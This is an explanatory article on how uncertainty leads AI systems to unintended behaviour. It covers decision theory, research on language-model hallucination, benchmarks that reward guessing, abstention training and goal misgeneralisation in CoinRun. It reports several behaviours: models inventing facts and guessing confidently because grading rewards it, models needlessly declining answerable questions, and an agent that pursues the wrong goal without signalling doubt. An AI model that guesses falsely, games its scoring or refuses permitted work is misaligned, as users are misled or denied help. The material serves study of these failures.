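# Uncertainty in AI systems and how it leads to unintended behaviour

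## What uncertainty is and how it leads to unintended behaviour

An AI system is uncertain when it has to choose what to say or do without knowing everything that bears on the choice. Most systems in practical use are uncertain most of the time. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, answers questions about facts that its training text mentioned once or not at all. A driverless car cannot see a child behind a parked van. Both are called agents, meaning systems that take in information and act on it. David Poole and Alan Mackworth write in *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of their textbook on artint.info, that agents in real surroundings have to decide on incomplete information, and that even when they look for more they rarely learn the exact state of the world.

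Uncertainty is not harmful in itself. People often act on incomplete information and mostly manage, because they check, ask, wait or leave a margin for error. Problems arise when a system handles its uncertainty in a way its designers would not have wanted. It may state a guess as a fact, apply a habit in a situation where it no longer works, or continue when a sensible person would have stopped to ask. (A system can also be uncertain about what its goal is, which some researchers hope to put to good use.) Explaining how such behaviour arises requires some terms from statistics and decision theory.

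### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians sort uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it, as when a doctor has not yet seen a patient's blood test. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, such as the spin of a fair roulette wheel, and no further information available to the system would remove it.

One prediction can contain both. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate them with the law of total variance:

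Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

Here y is the outcome and θ stands for the unknown facts about how outcomes arise. The first term is the randomness that would remain, on average, for someone who knew θ. The second is the extra spread that comes from not knowing it. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time, and heads scores 1 and tails 0. The total variance of the next toss is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. A coin known to be fair also has a variance of 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric. The right forecast is 50% for both coins, so no one could tell from the forecast alone which coin is being tossed. A few trial tosses would leave little doubt about which way the first coin is biased and so improve its forecast, but no number of tosses would improve the forecast for the fair coin.

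Haußmann and colleagues list four sources of epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the same kind does not remove all of them. First, repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models. Second, a different sample of data would have produced a different model. Third, the family of models may be unable to express the truth, however much data it receives. Fourth, the data may come from a setting unlike the one where the system has to work.

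The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model used to describe the situation. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a die roll, the standard example of chance, is deterministic for anyone with enough microscopic detail about the throw, and random only in models that leave that detail out. The one exception they allow is radioactive decay, which in standard quantum mechanics is random by physical law, so no richer model makes it predictable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument with a coin toss and uses it to define epistemic uncertainty, in practical terms, as whatever uncertainty the available experiments can reduce. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, adds that engineers can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty by measuring an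 additional feature of each case.

Even with a fixed model, the right probability depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a die has landed on six. Someone who saw it should give six a probability of 1, someone who heard only that the number is even should give it 1/3, and someone who heard nothing should give it 1/6. The textbook at artint.info explains that probability in this sense measures the agent's ignorance, and that a value between 0 and 1 does not mean the proposition is partly true.

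*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a theorem that shows why it is difficult to classify uncertainty as aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible). The proof constructs a case in which the answer depends entirely on one hidden fact, which is equally likely to be either of two ways. Ordinary data from the setting where the system operates contain no information about that fact, so the uncertainty stays at one bit, that of a fair coin toss, however many examples the system sees. A single observation of a different kind reveals the fact and removes the uncertainty. Classifying this uncertainty as aleatoric would put something in the irreducible class that one observation can resolve, while classifying it as epistemic would put something in the reducible class that no amount of training data can reduce. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what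 kinds of evidence the system can collect.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are hard to separate in measurement as well as in theory. A common method trains several copies of a model, then estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much the copies disagree and aleatoric uncertainty from how spread out each copy's own predictions are. *Position* (2025), a critique of such methods for language-model agents, cites experiments in which each estimate also tracked what the other is meant to measure. The aleatoric estimate identified unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic one, and the epistemic estimate indicated noise in human labels about as well as the aleatoric one. Part of the confusion arises because researchers use the same two terms for different quantities, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out.

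The distinction is still worth keeping, mainly because it leads us to ask whether a system could, with reasonable effort, find out what it doesn't know. Suppose a user asks a language model to write a post announcing a new research job, but doesn't specify the length, tone or audience. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise an earlier method, by Hou and colleagues, for labelling this sort of ambiguity aleatoric, which means it can't be reduced, while proposing to reduce it by asking the user what they meant. Engineers who treat the ambiguity as noise will at best build a system that abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or act when its confidence is too low. If they treat it as missing knowledge instead, they have a reason to let the system ask a question or look something up, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recommend.

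### Why rules run out

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, for decades the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use an example from dentistry to explain why a system needs probabilities rather than rules alone. *Quantifying Uncertainty*, a set of Portland State University lecture slides on the relevant chapter, goes through the example. The rule "a toothache means a cavity" is false because gum disease and abscesses also cause toothaches. Adding those causes to the rule helps a little, but the list has no obvious end. The reverse rule, that a cavity means a toothache, also fails because many cavities cause no pain.

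The slides give three reasons why no amount of patching will do:

- **Laziness.** Compiling the complete list of conditions and exceptions is far too much work.
- **Theoretical ignorance.** Medical science has no complete theory of the subject.
- **Practical ignorance.** Even someone who knew every rule might be unsure about a particular patient, because nobody has run all the necessary tests.

These roughly match three of the situations in which AI systems go wrong. Practical ignorance is incomplete data, where the general rules are fine but some fact about this patient, road or request is missing. Theoretical ignorance is ignorance of the environment, where the system or its designers do not know how things work where it acts. Laziness corresponds to the complexity of decisions, though the word doesn't make this obvious. *Quantifying Uncertainty*, a lecture by Lascarides for students at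 Edinburgh, replaces it with "complexity" and adds that rules may be too hard to use even once someone has written them down.

The last match is the loosest, because laziness in the dental example is mostly that of the person writing the rules, whereas a decision can also be too large for the machine to compute. In the board game Go, for example, both players see every stone but still cannot work through all the continuations. More computation might reduce that sort of ignorance, but more data would not.

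The textbook instead summarises everything the rules leave out as a probability. The slides give the example of a trip to the airport. A traveller who reasons by rules can claim that leaving 25 minutes before the flight is enough, which is probably false, or that it is enough provided there is no accident on the bridge, no rain, no flat tyre and so on, which is true but useless. A traveller who reasons with probabilities can say that leaving 25 minutes ahead works with probability 0.04, 90 minutes with 0.70, 120 minutes with 0.95, and a full day with 0.9999.

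To choose a departure time, the traveller needs probabilities, utilities (numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be), and a rule for combining the two. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. Suppose the traveller cares only about time. Leaving 120 minutes ahead instead of 90 adds half an hour and cuts the risk of missing the flight by 25 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if missing the flight is worse than waiting two hours. Leaving a day ahead adds another 22 hours and cuts the risk by about 5 more points, so it is worthwhile only if missing the flight is worse than waiting about 18 days.

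### Beliefs about a world in partial view

Partial observability is the condition of an agent that sees only part of the state of the world and must infer the rest. The standard model of it has four ingredients. The state is how things really are, including what the agent cannot see. The observation is what reaches the agent through its sensors or its text input. The belief is a set of probabilities, one for each state the world might be in. The action is what the agent does, and it has to rest on the belief, since the state itself is out of view. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each state s′:

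new belief(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief(s)

The sum over all earlier states s updates the old belief to account for the effects of the action. The factor in front gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others. The sign ∝ means the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The old belief affects the new one more than one might expect. In an example from the Portland slides, one patient in 10,000 has meningitis, 80% of meningitis patients have a stiff neck, and 10% of all patients have one. After observing a stiff neck, the doctor should put the probability of meningitis at 0.8 × 0.0001 / 0.1, or 8 in 10,000. The stiff neck makes meningitis eight times as likely, but meningitis is still very unlikely. An agent that simply picks the explanation that best fits a striking observation ignores its old belief about how likely that explanation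 was.

In this framework, it can make sense to act purely to learn, as when a robot turns its camera before moving its arm. Computing the best action for every possible belief is infeasible in most realistic problems, so working systems only approximate this ideal. Language models keep no explicit table of beliefs, but they have, or can produce on request, some degree of confidence in an answer.

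A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration on some kinds of questions. If a system gives 200 answers with 80% confidence and gets all 100 easy ones right but only 60 of the 100 hard ones, it is right 80% of the time overall. Someone who uses it only for hard questions will find it badly overconfident.

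Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a car that learned to drive in dry weather may encounter snow, or a medical model trained at one hospital may be used on patients at another. Haußmann and colleagues class the resulting uncertainty about whether the model still applies as epistemic, and note that gathering more data from the original setting does not remove it. The system may also fail to signal the shift, because most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Whether the reported uncertainty rises after a shift depends on the method, so the estimates can be least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

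### Two senses of misalignment

"Misalignment" can mean any behaviour that departs from what the designers intended or, more narrowly, the consistent pursuit of a goal they did not intend. A cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because of dust on its camera is misaligned only in the broader sense. A robot that has learned to reduce visible dirt, and competently sweeps it under the carpet day after day, is misaligned in both senses.

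A fair objection to using "misalignment" this broadly is that the word would then cover every bug. The robot with the dusty camera had nothing wrong with its aims, but it lacked a fact. On this view, a mistake made from ignorance is a failure of capability, which better sensors, more data or a bigger model will fix. Some of the literature does keep the two apart. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as performing the intended function accurately, consistently and robustly, including under distribution shift, and separately defines responsibility as the alignment of behaviour with ethical principles and social values. Under these definitions, the vase incident would be a failure of reliability.

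Designers cannot build a robot that always knows where the vase is, but they can choose how it acts when it is unsure. They decide whether it slows down when the picture is blurred, whether it can call for help, and whether its training rewards speed so heavily that it never does. Two robots with identical, equally dusty cameras can behave quite differently because their instructions and incentives differ.

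The reply seems right, but it does not fully answer the objection. Recognising uncertainty is itself a capability, and a system that lacks it cannot follow instructions about what to do when uncertain, however good they are. Lacking a fact is therefore a matter of capability, how the system acts when uncertain is a matter of design, and recognising the uncertainty is partly both. The broad sense of "unintended behaviour" is useful because it covers all three, provided nobody concludes that a system wants something unintended just because it did something unintended.

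### Acting, asking or holding back

A small calculation shows how much the outcome depends on what a system does with an uncertain belief. In this example, the system believes that a folder contains only temporary files. Deleting the folder gains 10 if the belief is right and loses 90 if it is wrong. Leaving the folder alone gains 0. Asking someone subtracts 1 from the result but reveals whether the belief is right.

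If the system's confidence p is well calibrated, acting is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90 on average. Asking is worth 10p − 1, because the system loses 1 by asking, then acts and gains 10 if its belief was right, or refrains if it was wrong. Acting is better than refraining when 100p − 90 > 0, or when p is above 90%. Acting is better than asking when 100p − 90 > 10p − 1, or when p is above 89/90 (about 98.9%). Asking is better than refraining when p is above 10%.

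| Confidence | Act | Ask | Refrain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −85 | −0.5 | 0 | Refrain |
| 50% | −40 | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 8 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 5 | 8.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 9 | 8.9 | 0 | Act |

In the 95% row, acting is worth 5, so a designer who compares only acting and refraining will let the system go ahead. It will be right 19 times in 20, and the average result will look good. But one deletion in twenty will destroy something valuable, which asking first would have prevented. Asking is worth 8.5, because the question subtracts only a tenth of the value of a success.

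The threshold depends on the stakes and on the penalty for asking. If that penalty is c, acting is better than asking only when the expected loss from error, 90(1 − p), is smaller than c. With a penalty of 5, the system should stop asking when its confidence is above about 94.4%. With a penalty of 9 or more, asking is never the best choice, since either acting or refraining does at least as well at every level of confidence. People who dislike interruptions are in effect setting c high, and they may be right to. The calculation also assumes that the answer is accurate. If a person approves every request without reading it, asking adds the penalty without reducing the risk.

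Asking can also help more when the system is less uncertain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measure how informative a question is by its expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty that the answer brings. For a yes-or-no belief, that gain peaks at 1 bit at 50% confidence and falls to 0.47 bits at 90%. Yet in this example, asking improves on the best alternative by 4 points at 50% and by 8 points at 90%. At 50% the system would have held back anyway, so the answer can only help it make a gain it would have missed. At 90% the system is on the verge of an action that would bring a large loss if it is wrong, and the answer can prevent that loss.

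### Three ways to go wrong

The same figures illustrate three distinct failures. The first is that the system does not represent its uncertainty. It acts on the most likely interpretation of the situation as if it were certain. If that interpretation is right 60% of the time, acting on it loses 30 on average, whereas asking a question would gain 5. Instructing such a system to ask when in doubt has no effect, because nothing inside it marks the case as doubtful.

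A system can also represent its uncertainty wrongly. Suppose it reports 99% confidence in beliefs that are true only 80% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.9, so it acts. That choice is correct given its estimates, but in reality acting loses 10 on average, while asking would have gained 7. Distribution shift is a common cause of this failure, because a system that was well calibrated in testing can stay just as confident in new conditions where it is right less often.

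Finally, a system can represent its uncertainty correctly and still act when it should ask. If it is correctly 70% confident, acting loses 20 on average and asking gains 6. It may act anyway because its designers gave it no way to ask, its training counted a question as a failure, or the payoffs in its training differed from the ones its designers intended. For example, if a success scored 10 in training and an error scored 0, acting at confidence p is worth 10p and asking is worth 10p − 1. Acting is then better at every level of confidence above zero, so better calibration would not change what the system does.

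## Language models that guess when they do not know

A language model that lacks a fact will often make one up. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination. In May 2025, OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and three co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

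*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this guessing to both stages of a model's training. Pretraining fits the model to a vast body of text, producing a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. The paper argues that pretraining makes some fabrication statistically unavoidable, and that post-training fails to remove it because developers judge models by tests on which guessing scores better than answering "I don't know".

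### From writing to classifying

False statements in the training text obviously cause some errors. To show that they are not the whole cause, Kalai and colleagues assume a training text with no falsehoods in it and prove that a base model would still produce some. The proof shows that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, in four steps:

1. Sort all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E. "I don't know" counts as valid.
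2. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid.
3. Use the language model to take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, label the statement valid. Otherwise label it invalid.
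4. Match each mistake on the test to falsehoods that the model writes.

The last step needs some explanation. Suppose the test-taker accepts a false statement. The model must then write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, while the test presents it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model writes the falsehood at least twice as often as the test presents it. Suppose instead that the test-taker rejects a true statement, because the model gave it a low probability. A calibrated model gives low-rated statements about as much probability in total as the text does. Few of those statements can be true, since errors far outnumber truths, so most of that probability goes to false ones. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the bound:

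error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it rates above the threshold and their total probability in the text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever it is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its fit to the text.

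As an example of the bound, suppose the source of the text always gives a certain woman's birthday correctly, but the training sample leaves her out. The model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. No date is above it, so δ is 0 and the test-taker rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| is 2. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365, or about 99.7%.

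The theorem covers models that imitate text closely, as base models do, so it does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never gives to these prompts, so δ is 1 and the theorem's bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

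### Facts that appear only once

Turning this into a forecast requires knowing how often a model will be asked a question whose answer is missing from its training text. Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed how to estimate this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20 of every 100 birthday statements in a body of text concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20 of the next 100 birthday statements from the same source will concern someone whose birthday is not in the text. The share of facts that appear exactly once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates how much the text leaves out. The predicted errors come from facts the model never saw, not from the singletons, which it may well have memorised.

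The 2024 theorem put the hallucination rate of a calibrated base model at roughly the singleton rate or higher, but did not deal with questions or with "I don't know" as a reply. The 2025 paper adds both. For arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, it proves that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only one million examples, the allowance for chance grows to nearly 12 percentage points and the bound falls to about 8%. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can do almost this well: at 100 million examples, some training method keeps the error rate below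 about 20.1%.

Country capitals appear often in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero and models rarely get them wrong. Other hallucinations need a different explanation. Models have often invented book and article references, even though real ones usually appear in several places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Models also miscount letters, probably because they process text in chunks of several letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, when it has one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. More training text would not obviously fix either problem.

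### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" where the training text would have stated a fact. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning (training by reward). Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, because it has to abstain where the text would have stated a fact. But worse calibration does not imply more abstention, since a post-trained model can also depart from the text by becoming more confident in its guesses.

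Tests encourage guessing because most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore always scores 0, while a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. The scoring is the same as at the end of the previous section, where success earned points and errors lost none, except that here even asking for clarification scores 0.

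In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks, or standard tests, scored the answer "I don't know". Eight came from two popular leaderboards, and the other two were SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grading model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so even there an invented answer may score higher than "I don't know".

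OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would be enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

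The *Nature* paper reran the comparison with the newer GPT-5-mini, which scored 16.0% accuracy against 20.6% for o4-mini. With a prompt stating that only right answers would count and that the models should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained on 63% of the questions, not because it knew less.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

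Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). At confidence p, a guess is then worth p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). For a model that is 60% confident, the rule works out as follows:

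| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. Unlike earlier hallucination tests, the proposal would change the main benchmarks instead of adding a specialised one, and it would tell the model the penalty. One model could then score best at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it abstains. If the penalty were hidden, a high one would favour models that abstain often, and a low one would favour models that rarely abstain.

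The *Nature* paper tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. On the ordinary test, this reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question included a stated penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also helped at a stated penalty of zero, but for that test it was changed to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

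Stating the rule had some effect even without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### How models score in late 2026

The best-known current test that penalises errors is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

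Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and leaves the other 36% unanswered or partly answered. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon would have scored about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

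Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. Carbon's rate is 11%, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest at 4%, and Fable 5.1's works out at roughly 69%. Artificial Analysis reported that in April 2026 the lowest rate was 17%, for Grok 4.20, and the highest accuracy was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise in top accuracy since April probably understates the improvement. The low hallucination rates show that a leading model can abstain on most of what it does not know, although not every leading model does.

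### Training models to abstain

Experiments on smaller models have tested how changing the training reward affects abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a right-or-wrong reward with a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the right-or-wrong reward, but the model continued to abstain on some questions under the three-way reward.

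The training method explains the difference. For each question the model writes a group of replies, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. A right-or-wrong reward never makes abstaining more likely. Errors and abstentions both score 0, so a group containing only those has no effect, and a group with at least one right answer makes abstaining less likely. With the three-way reward, a group of errors and abstentions makes abstaining more likely, while a group that contains a right answer still tends to make it less likely.

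Training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with the same three-way reward and found that early in training, most groups contained only errors and abstentions. The model learned to abstain before it had found the right answers it was capable of, and it kept abstaining, which the paper calls an "abstention trap". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such collapses mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the programme of Kalai and colleagues. Even when a scoring rule makes abstaining at the right moments the best policy, training may not find that policy.

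Its proposed fix is close to a method by Damani and colleagues, who reward right answers and also score the model's stated confidence. They use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). *Abstention as an Action* adds that correctness must count for more than the confidence score. If the Brier penalty counted double, an honest attempt at a hard question, with a 20% chance of success and a stated confidence of 20%, would earn an average reward of 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so training would favour giving up on hard questions.

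Milder changes have had some success. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the reward for abstaining according to how consistently the model answered the same question. Accuracy held steady, but the method beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

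A fixed penalty for wrong answers also trains the model to use a single confidence threshold. With a penalty of 1, the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% confident, even if the user needs a different threshold. Some researchers have trained a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead proposes training for explicit targets that can be finely adjusted, which is much closer to what Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

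### How much grading explains

One objection to the paper is that it overstates the role of benchmarks. The survey shows that tests reward guessing, and *TruthRL* shows that a right-or-wrong training reward produces guessing, but neither shows how much public leaderboards influence how companies train their models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks encourage guessing but lists further causes of overconfidence. Reward models, which score replies during training, and language models used as judges can both favour confident and wordy replies. The paper also argues that models lack a mechanism for estimating what they don't know.

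In OpenAI's own comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy. The company released it anyway, so leaderboards evidently did not determine the decision. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory that models guess because grading rewards it. Kalai and colleagues can reply that they describe grading as a barrier to better methods, which need not stop every developer. They can add that a reward model which favours confident replies is another grader that rewards guessing.

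That reply does not explain the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. Those four models were given the exact penalty for an error and still guessed too often. If their confidence had been accurate and they had only lacked an incentive to abstain, the stated penalty should have been enough. It seems more likely that they were also overconfident, although training under the old grading may have caused that too. New scoring rules would reveal this overconfidence, but developers would still have to train the models to correct it.

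The other main objection is that a model encouraged to abstain may also decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence, and in a test of 50 items GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini needlessly declined 10% of the answerable ones. A model that refuses too often is annoying, and people may stop using it. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon but also many more wrong ones, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That view might be reasonable for someone collecting ideas to check later, but it would hardly be reasonable for someone looking up a drug dose.

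Kalai and colleagues would answer that this is why the threshold should be adjustable. An unsure model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail, ask a question or search the web instead of guessing or abstaining, although if the search fails, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly may have to estimate how much harm a wrong answer could do. They give the example of a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, and a made-up capacity limit for a lift, which could do a great deal.

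## A game agent that learned the wrong goal

Training can fail to teach a system what its designers want, just as it can fail to teach it facts. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which the only reward was a single coin at the far right of every level.

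In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin in each level and nothing for anything else, and it learned to cross the levels reliably. The researchers then placed the coin at random spots in new levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

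This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the system keeps its skills but behaves as though it had a different goal from the one its designers intended. If the agent had simply lost its skills, it would have died or got stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its raw score overstates how much it pursues coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun*, which got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin's position was random, compared with 55.5% for a script that only moved or jumped to the right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

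When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Placing it at random in more levels reduced the misses further.

### Two goals that fit the same training

In the original training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are equal, and any strategy that is best for one is best for the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals when this holds in every training situation, and proves that an agent trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

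Bayes' rule shows why more levels of the same kind do not help:

new odds (coin : end) = old odds × P(rewards | coin) / P(rewards | end)

Both goals predict the same rewards, so the fraction is 1 for every level. A learner that starts out favouring "reach the end" by nine to one will still favour it by nine to one after a million such levels. If the coin is moved, the goals predict different rewards, and an ideal reasoner could tell which goal is right after running past the coin once. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and they need more than one such level because each adjusts them only slightly. But they have built-in preferences for some solutions over others, called inductive biases, which play the same role as the old odds.

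Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour goals that depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. They showed such a bias in a maze game, where they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training gave no reason to rank colour above shape, so the preference must have come from the learner.

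The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. One could object that the designers also chose the levels, and that always putting the coin at the end was itself poor specification. Shah and colleagues accept much of this and describe the feedback as underspecified, but they insist that none of it was wrong. Checking the reward function for mistakes would therefore not have revealed the problem.

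### Why the agent gives no warning

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent would hesitate when the coin was in an unusual place, as a person might. They let the agent hand over individual moves to an expert, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. The first agent handed over a move whenever its choice of action was unusually uncertain, for example when its most likely action had a low probability compared with those on its training levels.

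Asking helped under all five measures of uncertainty tested, but the agent rarely asked when it met the coin. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random moments, without measuring uncertainty, worked significantly better.

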